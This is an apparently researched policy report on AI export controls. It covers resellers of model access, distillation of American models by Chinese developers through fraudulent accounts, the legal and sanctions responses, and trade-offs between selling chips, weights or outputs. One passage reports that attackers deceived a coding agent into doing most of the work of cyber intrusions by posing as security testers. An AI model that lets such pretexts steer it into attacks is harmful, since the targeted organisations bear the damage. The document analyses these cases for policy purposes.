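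Patterns of use are the most promising check, because a reseller can disguise its name more easily than the behaviour of its many customers. But resale services mix traffic from different accounts and cloud platforms, which can make misuse hard to detect, according to MITRE's *AI Service Proxies*. The content of requests is not conclusive either. For example, requests in Chinese from an account in Singapore could come from users in China or from Singaporeans.

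Even an accurate check can flag more legitimate customers than barred ones. Suppose that 10,000 of a provider's million accounts belong to barred users. A check that catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 2 per cent of everyone else would flag 9,000 barred users and 19,800 legitimate ones. The provider could pay staff to review each case, or suspend all 28,800 accounts and wait for complaints.

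Under Anthropic's terms, the customer bears most of the losses from such mistakes. Anthropic can suspend an account if it reasonably believes that the customer or one of its users has broken the rules. It promises to make reasonable efforts to give notice and to restore access once the problem is fixed, but accepts no liability for the customer's losses in the meantime. Customers are also responsible for all activity under their accounts, including the fees, so a customer whose account is hijacked is in a similar position.

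### Penalties for resellers

By early December 2026, no government appeared to have publicly penalised or prosecuted anyone simply for selling a barred buyer access to a hosted model. One reason is that most such sales break a contract rather than an export rule, so a prosecutor would need something more, such as stolen payment cards, hijacked accounts or a buyer under sanctions. The nearest American precedent is Ali Amirnazmi's conviction over the ChemPlan software, but it depended on sanctions against Iran, and the United States has no equally broad sanctions against China.

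Many of the resellers are also in China, outside the reach of American courts. Zhang and colleagues write that the resellers break Chinese rules on AI services as well as the providers' terms. But according to Qian, the Chinese government isn't especially motivated to stop Chinese developers from using American models.

That leaves the providers, which can close accounts and block servers. Team Cymru has given them the addresses it found. A provider could also claim damages, but Anthropic's terms give it little reason to. They exclude lost profits and limit each side's liability for most breaches to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, so a reseller that had paid $50,000 would owe at most $50,000. Courts often refuse to apply such limits to fraud, but Anthropic would first have to identify the reseller. Most disputes under the terms also go to arbitration, which is usually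 private, so a provider could win a case without the public hearing of it.

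## Can purchased outputs be used to build a competing model?

Some buyers want a model's answers so they can train their own model on them, which is called distillation. Distillation can pass on much of a strong model's skill at particular tasks, even if the buyer sees only text bought through an API. But the buyer needs a fairly good model to start from and chips to train and run it, and the copy usually falls short of the original. American companies and officials accuse Chinese developers of distilling on a huge scale, mostly through resold access and fraudulent accounts.

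### How a student learns from a teacher

A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then picking one. In distillation, a "student" model learns to predict what a "teacher" model would write. An algorithm adjusts the student's weights to reduce the mismatch between their probabilities, which engineers usually measure like this:

L = −Σₜ Σᵥ p(v | cₜ) · ln q(v | cₜ)

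Here cₜ is all the text before position t. At that position, the teacher gives token v probability p and the student gives it q. The formula adds up the mismatch over every token in the vocabulary and every position in the answer. L is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

To calculate this, a developer needs the teacher's whole list of probabilities, which can run to more than 100,000 numbers for each token of the answer. A company that distils its own model has them. An API customer usually sees only the token the teacher picked, yₜ, and has to use a simpler formula:

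L = −Σₜ ln q(yₜ | cₜ)

This is the ordinary formula for training a language model, applied to text that another model wrote.

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". The teacher gives Canberra a probability of 0.90, Sydney 0.06 and Melbourne 0.04, while the student gives them 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10. With the full list, the mismatch is 0.77. A buyer who sees only the word "Canberra" gets −ln 0.50, or 0.69, and can't tell that the student rates Sydney far too highly. But if the buyer asked the same question thousands of times, about 6 per cent of the answers would be Sydney and 4 per cent Melbourne, and the average mismatch would be about 0.77. The buyer can therefore get the same information from text alone, but needs many more answers. In practice, a buyer asks many different questions instead of repeating one, and relies on the student to generalise.

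Recent models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and providers often hide some or all of it. This reasoning is more useful for distillation than the answer, because the student model can learn the steps. A buyer can also have the teacher model set problems for the student or grade its attempts, without the student copying the teacher's text.

Distillation weakens the Defense Science Board task force's reassurance that taking a product apart rarely reveals how its maker produced it. A model's answers don't reveal how its developer trained it either, but a distiller with enough of those answers can train a different model to do much the same things without knowing how the original was trained.

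### How much ability passes through text

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares two ways of training a smaller model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained several models on only the text of about 800,000 examples that it had prepared with R1, its reasoning model. One of these, built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, scored 72.6 per cent on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, against 79.8 per cent for R1. DeepSeek also trained the same base model without R1's outputs, by letting it attempt problems and rewarding correct answers for more than 10,000 steps. That version scored 47.0 per cent. But DeepSeek owned R1 and so had all of its reasoning, which a customer might not get.

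A much smaller dataset can also improve a model. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with reasoning and answers from a Google Gemini model. After 26 minutes of training on 16 H100 chips, the student solved 15 of the 30 AIME problems, up from 8. A thousand examples are too few to teach much mathematics, so the student had probably learned the mathematics in its earlier training and learned from Gemini's outputs to work through a problem at length.

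Chinese researchers have published similar projects that use the outputs of American models for training. Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters story based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes one at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and made 10,750 bilingual examples to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method appeals to developers because they pay for a hard question once and can reuse the answer indefinitely.

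The answers can also be cheap. At $25 per million tokens, 800,000 answers averaging 5,000 tokens each would cost $100,000, a tiny fraction of what a leading model costs to develop.

Earlier attempts at distillation worked less well. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters liked the models' responses, but the models had mostly picked up ChatGPT's style and improved little on tasks that the training data didn't cover. The newer distilled models were larger and learned from written-out reasoning, which probably explains part of the difference. Competition mathematics is also an easy case for distillation, because a developer can check the answers and discard the wrong ones.

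Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that, in the company's own research, distillation helped a student model gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the exchanges contained little about either subject. Anthropic wants governments to act against distillers, so it has a reason to stress this risk. But the finding is plausible, because general reasoning helps with almost any task. If it is right, a provider can't make distillation safe just by refusing dangerous questions.

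### What the buyer still has to supply

A company that distills a model never receives that model's weights. The student model it trains has its own weights, often far fewer, and the company has to run it on chips it owns or rents. An export rule that keeps Claude's weights in the United States therefore still works as written, even if a Chinese company trains a student on Claude's answers.

The developer also has to supply a student model that has already had most of its training. All the students in these experiments had been through pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from trillions of tokens of text, and distillation contributed to the later stage, post-training. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution likewise separates the two stages in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). He expects barriers to distillation to slow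 some Chinese developers' intermediate releases, and limits on rented chips to have a major effect on the pretraining of their flagship models.

Training on a model's outputs doesn't transfer all of its abilities. A student model can't learn what nobody asked the teacher model to demonstrate, and a small student may imitate the form of an argument that it can't carry out reliably. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that a White House memo of April 2026 accused foreign developers of large-scale distillation but acknowledged that the copies don't match the full capabilities of the originals. The student may also not learn the teacher's refusals, since a distiller can leave them out of the training data. Anthropic says its safeguards don't transfer.

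It's harder to say how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The experiments can't settle this because they measure how much distillation can improve a student model's results on a few tests, not how much it contributed to a particular commercial model.

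### The accusations

For some time, American companies had suspected Chinese groups of distilling their models. Microsoft researchers noticed in 2024 that people allegedly linked to DeepSeek were extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, according to Just Security. The accusations made in 2026 were much more detailed.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. DeepSeek's requests included grading tasks, while the other two concentrated on coding and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

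Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence from connection records, the data attached to requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. It also said it had traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers. Outsiders can't check these claims without Anthropic's logs. The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much a company benefited, because one difficult coding task can take hundreds of them.

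In a letter dated 10 June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of generating more than 28.8 million exchanges, about 640,000 a day, through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Reuters, which saw the letter, reported in a story on Euronext that Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment. In its September report, Anthropic gave a much larger total for Alibaba of over 151 million exchanges from May to July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. The two counts overlap, so they should not be added together. Either the campaign grew after the letter, or Anthropic had missed much of it the first time.

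The next dispute concerned Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July and described as competitive with Claude Fable 5. Six days later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the government had "information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop the model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). But Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes him as saying that legitimate distillation plays a vital role in open innovation.

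The dates make it uncertain how much Fable could have contributed to K3. The public could use Fable only from 9 to 12 June and from 1 July, so Moonshot had less than three weeks of access before it released K3. At Alibaba's peak rate, a distiller could have collected more than 50 million exchanges in that time, and could have used them in post-training, which comes late in development. But Moonshot would have had very little time to train on exchanges from July, and K3's pretraining must have begun much earlier, so older Claude models could have contributed far more.

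On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It described distillation as "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies accused Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. They said Moonshot had distilled 18 American models, including Fable 5, as CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports. They also argued that DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million for training left out the cost of data obtained by distillation.

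The agencies were more cautious about the Chinese government, saying only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". Their advisory is still stronger evidence than a company's complaint, since they can collect evidence that Anthropic can't. But much of what they describe involves Anthropic's models, and they may have relied partly on its records, so the two accounts aren't fully independent.

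Two days later Anthropic published its September report, which describes further campaigns by seven Chinese developers since February. Anthropic says resellers had sold some of the developers transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. It also accuses Moonshot of answering some Kimi users with Claude and keeping the exchanges as training data. If so, a company can obtain a rival's outputs through people who don't know they are using the rival's model.

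### Replies from China

Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3's performance and attributes it to original changes to the model's architecture. That explanation doesn't rule out distillation, because a developer can both improve the architecture and train on a rival's answers. The Next Web reported that none of the six companies named in the September advisory responded to requests for comment.

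China's government has defended them. On 27 July, the Chinese Ministry of Commerce said in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) that the accusations lacked any evidence, and pointed to the short interval between the release of American and Chinese models. It also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The Chinese Ministry of Commerce (2026) went further on 9 September, calling distillation a neutral method that developers everywhere use and accusing Washington of double standards. It suggested that the allegations were meant to support unfair contract terms, such as broad geographical restrictions, and threatened countermeasures against any American action.

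MOFCOM is right that distillation is common in both countries. Anthropic calls it a legitimate method and says leading developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. According to *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026), the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate training data.

The comparison is weaker as a defence of fake accounts. Moonshot published Kimi K2.5 for anyone to download, so Thinking Machines didn't need to hide who it was. Anthropic sells access to Claude on terms that forbid this use and exclude Chinese companies. Even if those terms are unfair, as MOFCOM thinks, using a model under a false name is different from using it with permission.

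Chinese officials were more flexible in private. At meetings in Chengdu in July, they told American officials that they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, a US official told Reuters, but they made no concrete commitments. Chinese developers have since asked their regulator what separates ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection.

### Contracts, copyright and trade secrets

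No American law bans distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs, so a provider's clearest claim is for breach of contract. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to train a competing model without its permission, and OpenAI has a similar rule with some exceptions. What counts as competing can be unclear. A bank that uses Claude's answers to train a small model to sort its mail isn't offering a rival to Claude, but a company that sells the same model to other banks might be.

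A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it. A developer that buys saved conversations from a reseller may never have accepted Anthropic's terms. In that case, Anthropic's claim would be against the reseller, and Anthropic's own terms mostly cap the reseller's liability at a year's fees. Suing a Chinese developer directly would mean proving who was behind the accounts and collecting any damages in China.

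Copyright law gives model developers less protection. American copyright protects only works with a human author, as a federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), so text that a model writes by itself may have no owner. Anthropic and OpenAI also assign any rights they have in outputs to the customer, which makes it hard for them to sue over copying. Finally, copyright protects the wording of a text, but a distiller mostly wants to copy the model's skill.

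AI companies are also awkward plaintiffs, because they trained their own models on other people's writing. Fortune (2026) set Anthropic's accusations beside the $1.5 billion it had agreed to pay to settle a copyright case brought by authors. The two situations aren't identical, since the judge in that case had ruled in June 2025 that training on books was fair use, and the settlement concerned pirated copies. Anthropic could say that it, too, objects to how distillers got their material. But the fair-use ruling would also help a distiller that had got its material honestly.

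A trade-secret claim is more promising, though far from certain. Under US federal law, the owner must have taken reasonable steps to keep the information secret, and someone must have acquired it by improper means. Misrepresentation is improper but reverse engineering is not, so a provider has a stronger claim against a customer that used a false identity than against one that simply studied the answers it bought. A provider can hardly call an answer secret after sending it to the customer, but it has a better case for reasoning it deliberately hides.

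In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), a company had used a program to collect millions of insurance quotes from a rival's public website. Anyone could look up a single quote, but a federal appeals court held that taking so many might amount to stealing the secret database behind them. A provider could argue that millions of answers reveal its model in the same way. The distiller would reply that it trained a new model, whereas the company in *Compulife* copied a database.

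### Sanctions

Export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation at scale, as Osmonbekov (2026) points out. The April memo promised mainly to share information and help companies coordinate, which Lawfare found underwhelming. On 23 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation that crossed into intellectual property theft. By mid-October the government had not put any company on the list for such distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

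The two penalties would have different effects. The Entity List is the BIS blacklist on which Huawei appears, and a listed company's suppliers need a licence to send it items subject to the EAR. Listing would deprive Moonshot of chips and software but might not stop anyone from selling it a model's answers, because BIS has generally treated online use as a service outside the rules. Full Treasury sanctions would forbid Americans to provide that service, though a distiller that already uses false accounts could get answers as easily as before. The greater harm would be to its other business, since foreign banks and cloud companies tend to avoid sanctioned firms.

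Congress could instead make large-scale distillation unlawful in itself. Its definition of the offence would have to exclude a student who trains a small model on a few thousand answers, as well as the many companies that distil with permission. Kratsios and Anthropic both stress secrecy and scale. Secrecy is easier to define, because nobody has shown how many answers are too many, and in *s1* 1,000 were enough to improve a model.

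### Defences and who pays for them

Providers look for groups of accounts that send similar, coordinated requests, and exchange warnings with each other and with cloud companies. They also try to hide the model's reasoning from distillers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reports early evidence suggesting that the company's new methods had cut the amount of data distillers harvested by 90 to 99 per cent.

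Anthropic can't count exchanges it fails to recognise, so the true reduction may be smaller. But people familiar with Z.AI and Moonshot told Reuters that safeguards against distillation had slowed both companies, according to The Business Times. These sources are anonymous, and the new chip rule may be causing some of the delays. Still, the sources are closer to the developers than Anthropic is and have no obvious reason to make Anthropic look good.

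The defences can cause problems for honest customers. Anthropic's classifier for extraction attempts wrongly flags fewer than 0.1 per cent of requests, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. At a rate just under that, a provider handling 50 million legitimate requests a day would still wrongly flag almost 50,000 of them. Customers may also have to pay for blocked requests, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026). In some cases, Anthropic has stopped users from editing a conversation's history, which makes extraction harder but also limits developers who edit histories for other reasons. If a provider hides the model's reasoning, an engineer who gets a wrong answer can't see where the reasoning went wrong.

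More troublingly, the three agencies' September advisory suggested that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. A student model trained on such answers would learn mistakes, and its developer might not notice for months. But The Next Web points out that a wrongly suspected customer would also get worse answers and have no way of knowing. An engineer in that position may install the altered code, whereas being blocked would at least let them complain or go to another provider.

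One provider's defences can also lead distillers to switch to another provider. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations told Reuters that the company had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models as Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to use. None of these defences protects a model whose weights are public, because a distiller can run it privately and collect as many answers as its chips can produce, along with the full output probabilities, which API customers rarely see.

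## Is it safer to sell outputs than chips or weights?

A company can stop selling outputs at any time, but it can't take back chips or weights it has already sold. Outputs may still help a rival train a model. American officials and researchers disagree about what this means for export policy. Some want to sell AI as a service and keep the chips and weights, some want to sell chips so that foreign developers stay on American technology, and some want to restrict outputs too.

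### Selling the service

In August 2025, after the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell China a chip called the H20, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed in RAND's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025) that Chinese customers instead pay to use American chips remotely. A cloud company can end a rental at any stage and check whether the customer has links to the Chinese military. American companies also earn money twice, when Nvidia sells the chips to a cloud company and when that company rents them out. Each rental renewal is another chance to bargain, whereas a buyer of chips replaces them only every three to four years.

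Egan and Heim's argument about rented chips applies even more strongly to outputs, because the buyer can't retrain the model to remove its safeguards, as AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) points out.

Chip sales may also do little for American AI companies, since a chip can run anyone's model. According to AI Frontiers, Chinese developers trained 100 of their 103 models from 2024 on American hardware. Dean Ball, the main staff author of President Trump's executive order on AI exports, worried that the United States could help pay for foreign data centres that ended up running Chinese models.

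Selling access instead of chips works only if chips are hard to buy. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, note that owning chips can be cheaper than renting them and protects the customer from policy changes. A government that allows both kinds of sale therefore can't expect the most determined customers to choose access. Resellers and shell companies also make it harder for a provider to cut customers off.

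### Selling the chips

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, warned in late 2025 that China would win over much of the developing world with Huawei chips and DeepSeek models unless American technology was just as easy to buy. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, equated winning the AI race with market share. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued for years that cutting off Chinese customers helps Huawei. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that a shortage would push China to develop better chips of its own.

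The government adopted a version of this policy in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased the review of applications to sell China chips such as Nvidia's H200. BIS had previously expected to refuse these applications. Sales to China can't exceed half of sales to American users. BIS said controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to JD Supra's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

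In *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports*, Leicht argues that American controls had aimed to stop China from developing the most advanced models, while the H20 is mainly useful for running existing models. Banning it would therefore suggest to Beijing that Washington wanted to hold back the whole Chinese economy, and Beijing might retaliate, for instance by restricting rare materials. Chinese companies that keep using Nvidia chips also put off building software and hardware that work closely together. But Leicht isn't sure these benefits justify the sales, because each H20 sold to China could free a Huawei chip for export.

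There is little sign that chip sales make China dependent. Beijing has reportedly approved some imports only if the buyer also purchases Chinese chips, and Tang and Tran think the H200 may be a stopgap while Chinese production grows. DeepSeek is already adapting its software to run its models on Chinese chips, according to Just Security.

China is also a small market for Nvidia. Customers headquartered there provided about 8 per cent of its revenue in the quarter to July 2026 (Observer, *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy*, 2026). In November, Nvidia's interim chief executive said the company would stop selling H200s in China (International Business Times, *Jensen Huang's Nvidia Exit Could Hand China's AI Chip Market to Huawei*). Huang, who had resigned earlier that month, returned within a week of this announcement. According to *How Jensen Huang’s Nvidia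 return could deepen US rift over China* (2026), his return will probably widen the gap between a White House that wants steady relations with Beijing and an incoming Congress that wants tighter chip controls.

### Restricting the answers too

A third group argues that a dangerous answer does the same harm no matter who owns the chips. The Commerce Department acted on this view in June 2026 when it required licences for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* attributes the move partly to officials' suspicion that groups in China could use American models to attack US infrastructure. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) recommends restricting who can send requests to a model, what they can request and at what scale, alongside limits on computing power and checks on cloud customers.

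The best evidence for restricting outputs is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's coding agent against about thirty organisations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, and a small number of the intrusions succeeded. The attackers used a commercial service, so keeping the weights in the United States didn't stop them. But the case also supports selling services rather than chips or weights, because Anthropic detected the campaign, and no provider would have been monitoring the attackers if they had run a downloaded model on their own chips.

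A ban on American outputs achieves less if attackers can get similar help from open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski report that British and American government testers compared the open-weight model Kimi K3 with leading closed models in July 2026. One test used 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, a browser component. K3 never ran arbitrary code, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities. On a simulated corporate network, K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models.

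Attackers who lost access to American models would therefore have been worse off in July 2026. But the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less help than the testers did. AEI's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI* reports that a Chinese model released in June may match Mythos on cybersecurity. If it does, there is much less reason to withhold American outputs, but K3's results a month later make such a match harder to believe.

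RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* warns that the focus on access to advanced models may distract from basic security. The AI-run attacks seen so far mostly exploited familiar weaknesses, such as outdated software and default passwords. Fixing these would help against every attacker, including those whose models no government can switch off.

### An army, a software company and an ally

An army planning an operation is unlikely to send its plans to a server in Virginia, where an American company could read them. It needs its own chips and weights for secret work. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* reports that a nominee to lead the National Security Agency told Congress the Chinese army was "aggressively" seeking American chips. Selling chips is therefore the riskiest policy when the buyer is the Chinese army, especially as outsiders can hardly check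 who uses the chips once they are in China. If American companies sold only outputs, the army could still get help with work it could disguise, such as finding flaws in a foreign company's software. Restricting outputs would make this harder, though the army could turn to Kimi K3.

Outputs from American models would help a Shenzhen accounting software company write better software and compete with an American firm. But the harm to the United States would be commercial, and an American AI company would earn money from every request. If the Shenzhen company bought chips instead, Nvidia would be paid once and the chips would probably run a Chinese model. Restricting outputs is hardest to justify for this buyer, because it can download a good enough model and the restriction would confirm the fear Leicht describes, that Washington wants to slow China's whole economy. The main risk in serving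 it is that a company collecting answers for distillation could look much like it.

An allied government that uses a model to find flaws in its hospitals' computer systems poses little threat and mainly wants the service to continue. If it can buy only outputs, Washington can interrupt its work overnight. Chips would keep working after a change of policy, but the government would also need weights to run on them, and the weights of the best American models aren't for sale. A broad restriction on outputs hurts this buyer most, and the only security benefit would be to stop someone in the allied country from passing on access to an enemy.

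### What buyers fear

President Emmanuel Macron made the allies' case at the G7 summit in Évian on 17 June 2026, five days after the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic. At a lunch with Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, he warned of the damage if the United States "from one day to the next can turn off the switch", the National Law Review reports. He thought this would hurt American AI companies and the economies that relied on them. Stargardter reports in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* that Macron argued nobody would buy American AI if they feared losing it at any moment.

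Macron was glad that American officials took the dangers of advanced models seriously but called their response "strictly nationalist". His complaint was fair, though he also promised more money for French AI (Newsday, 2026) and so had an interest in making American suppliers look unreliable. Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or any remedy under their contracts. In *AI takes centre stage at G7*, Bertuzzi (2026) reports that Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, argued that restrictions shouldn't discriminate against trusted partners.

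The G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give approved countries or companies access to advanced American models. Like the nuclear fuel assurances, it would reassure buyers only if the promise were hard for the supplier to break. But the Commerce Secretary could change the list of approved Mythos users at any time.

Competitors quickly used the cut-off in their marketing. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Z.AI released GLM-5.2 the day after the letter and promised that any company could download and run it. The Japanese company Sakana advertised a model as free of "the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser see these releases as responses to the ban, but such models can't be trained overnight, so the ban can have affected little more than their timing and advertising.

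CEPA's *AI Confusion* links the move by American and European start-ups towards Chinese models to the models' low cost and to the freedom to run them in a company's own cloud. American start-ups had no reason to fear a ban on foreigners, so their move is better evidence that cheap open weights attract companies than that the June letter did damage.

A buyer that runs open weights at home is safe from a sudden cut-off but still needs chips, which usually come from Nvidia, and newer models, which Chinese developers may stop publishing. Few countries can avoid this dependence by building their own. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the cost of developing the most advanced models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the relevant computing power.

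Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that other countries negotiate guarantees of access, control the computers they run models on, keep open-weight models as a fallback and share resources with their neighbours. The government with the vulnerable hospitals could use American outputs every day and switch to a weaker model run at home if access were cut off. It would have to pay for spare chips and practise the switch, but a cutoff would then lower the quality of the service instead of ending it.

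### American companies in Abu Dhabi

A host country can also let an American company run its model there and then buy the service from that company. The largest such project is in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), where the Emirati company G42 is building a campus designed to use five gigawatts of power, which American companies will help operate. The campus's computing power is reserved for large American cloud companies and other approved providers, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). In return for access to American technology, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in data centres in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

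OpenAI and Oracle will operate Stargate UAE, the first part of the campus, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI to operate new AI cluster in Abu Dhabi’s Stargate UAE project*. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* estimates that it will have the computing power of about 253,000 H100 chips once the first two buildings open, and two million by early 2028. G42 probably owns the chips, and OpenAI will use them. The UAE is also becoming a larger customer. On 2 November 2026, its state oil company, ADNOC, announced that it would use an OpenAI platform to coordinate production and sales, according to UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

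To serve customers from a data centre in Abu Dhabi, OpenAI has to keep a copy of its weights there, so the security of the weights depends partly on a foreign government. A local data centre can keep sensitive data in the UAE and shorten delays. But Washington could still cut off access by sending OpenAI a letter like the one it sent Anthropic, which covered foreigners everywhere. If G42 owns the chips, the UAE would have a better fallback than an ordinary API customer, because G42 could try to run another model on them, such as the Emirati K2 Think, which is built on Alibaba's Qwen.

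The UAE can buy both AI services and chips. A July 2026 BIS rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), lets eight American companies receive advanced chips there without a licence. It gives the same treatment to UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, and to G42 and its affiliate Core42 until 6 April 2027. An American company may therefore sell the Emirati army the chips to run its own models. BIS treats the UAE as a trusted buyer, so its policy there depends more on who the customer is than on whether the customer buys a service or the chips to produce it.

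Hosting abroad carries physical risks too. An ally may host a data centre to make its AI service more reliable, but the building may become a target. Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain in March 2026, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. The Straits Times reports that Emirati officials now plan to spread much of the Stargate campus over several sites and may put some facilities underground.

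### Other places to draw the line

A rule could apply to models with certain abilities, large amounts of computing, particular customers or particular uses, whether someone runs the model or buys its outputs.

| Basis of the rule | What it would catch | What it would miss | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Models that pass a test of dangerous skills, whether companies sell the weights or the outputs | Weaker models that skilled people combine with good tools | Government testing centres, with developers' cooperation |
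| Volume of computing | Large training runs and very heavy use | A single dangerous answer, or work split between many accounts | Cloud companies for each customer; intelligence agencies for national totals |
| Customer | Known armies, blacklisted companies and their declared subsidiaries | Front companies, resellers and stolen accounts | Sellers, using government lists |
| Use | Forbidden work, whoever the customer is | Customers who lie about their purpose | Providers that can see the work; inspectors where chips have been sold |

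Capability is closest to what the June letter was meant to address, but it's hard to measure precisely. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on the V8 test, and the previous best open-weight model scored 24 per cent. If each score were a simple pass rate on 41 tasks, K3's would have a margin of error of about 14 points either way, more than the 8-point gap between the models. A threshold at 30 per cent could therefore restrict one model but not another that was just as dangerous. Testers would also need access before release, which American developers currently give only voluntarily.

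Rules on the volume of computing power can apply to a whole country. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that the number of chips China can buy matters far more than which ones. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) estimates that the United States has roughly ten times as much AI computing power as China and suggests aiming for a ratio of eight or nine to one. Representative John Moolenaar would stop sales whenever the ratio fell below ten to one. If the United States had 10 million chips and China had 1 million equally powerful ones, selling China another 250,000 would lower the ratio to eight to one. That might be acceptable under the article's proposal but not under Moolenaar's.

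Nobody knows how many chips China has. The Trump administration estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000. An error that large could matter more than the choice between a ratio of eight to one and ten to one.

Experts whom Tang and Tran consulted noted that a customer might get around a limit on each customer's computing by splitting a job between about ten groups of chips, so the limit might have to be ten times lower to catch it. Cloud companies would then have to monitor many more researchers and start-ups, and compare activity across accounts that may be unrelated.

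Rules based on the customer are the easiest to write, and governments and companies already use them. The UAE rule names approved companies, and Anthropic's terms exclude Chinese-owned ones. Customer-based rules also let a model reach an ally but not an enemy, which a capability threshold can't do by itself. But they work poorly against an army that uses someone else's name, and armies like that are the most important customers to exclude.

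A rule based on use would fit the Shenzhen accounting company best, because the company could keep buying outputs as long as it made accounting software, but the rule would be hard to enforce. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes the main check available for chip sales, comparing the buyer's stated purpose with its actual business. A provider of outputs can also read the requests, but the attackers in the 2025 espionage campaign deceived Anthropic's model by claiming they were testing security defences.

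Governments could combine these tests, as Chatham House suggests, because evading several is harder than evading one. They might require customer checks only for models above a capability threshold, as Anthropic does when it vets organisations that want Mythos but sells Fable more widely. An army would then need a convincing false identity to get the most dangerous outputs, while the accounting company could use an ordinary model without vetting. The allied government could get the stronger model too, but it would still need a commitment from Washington not to remove it from the approved list overnight.
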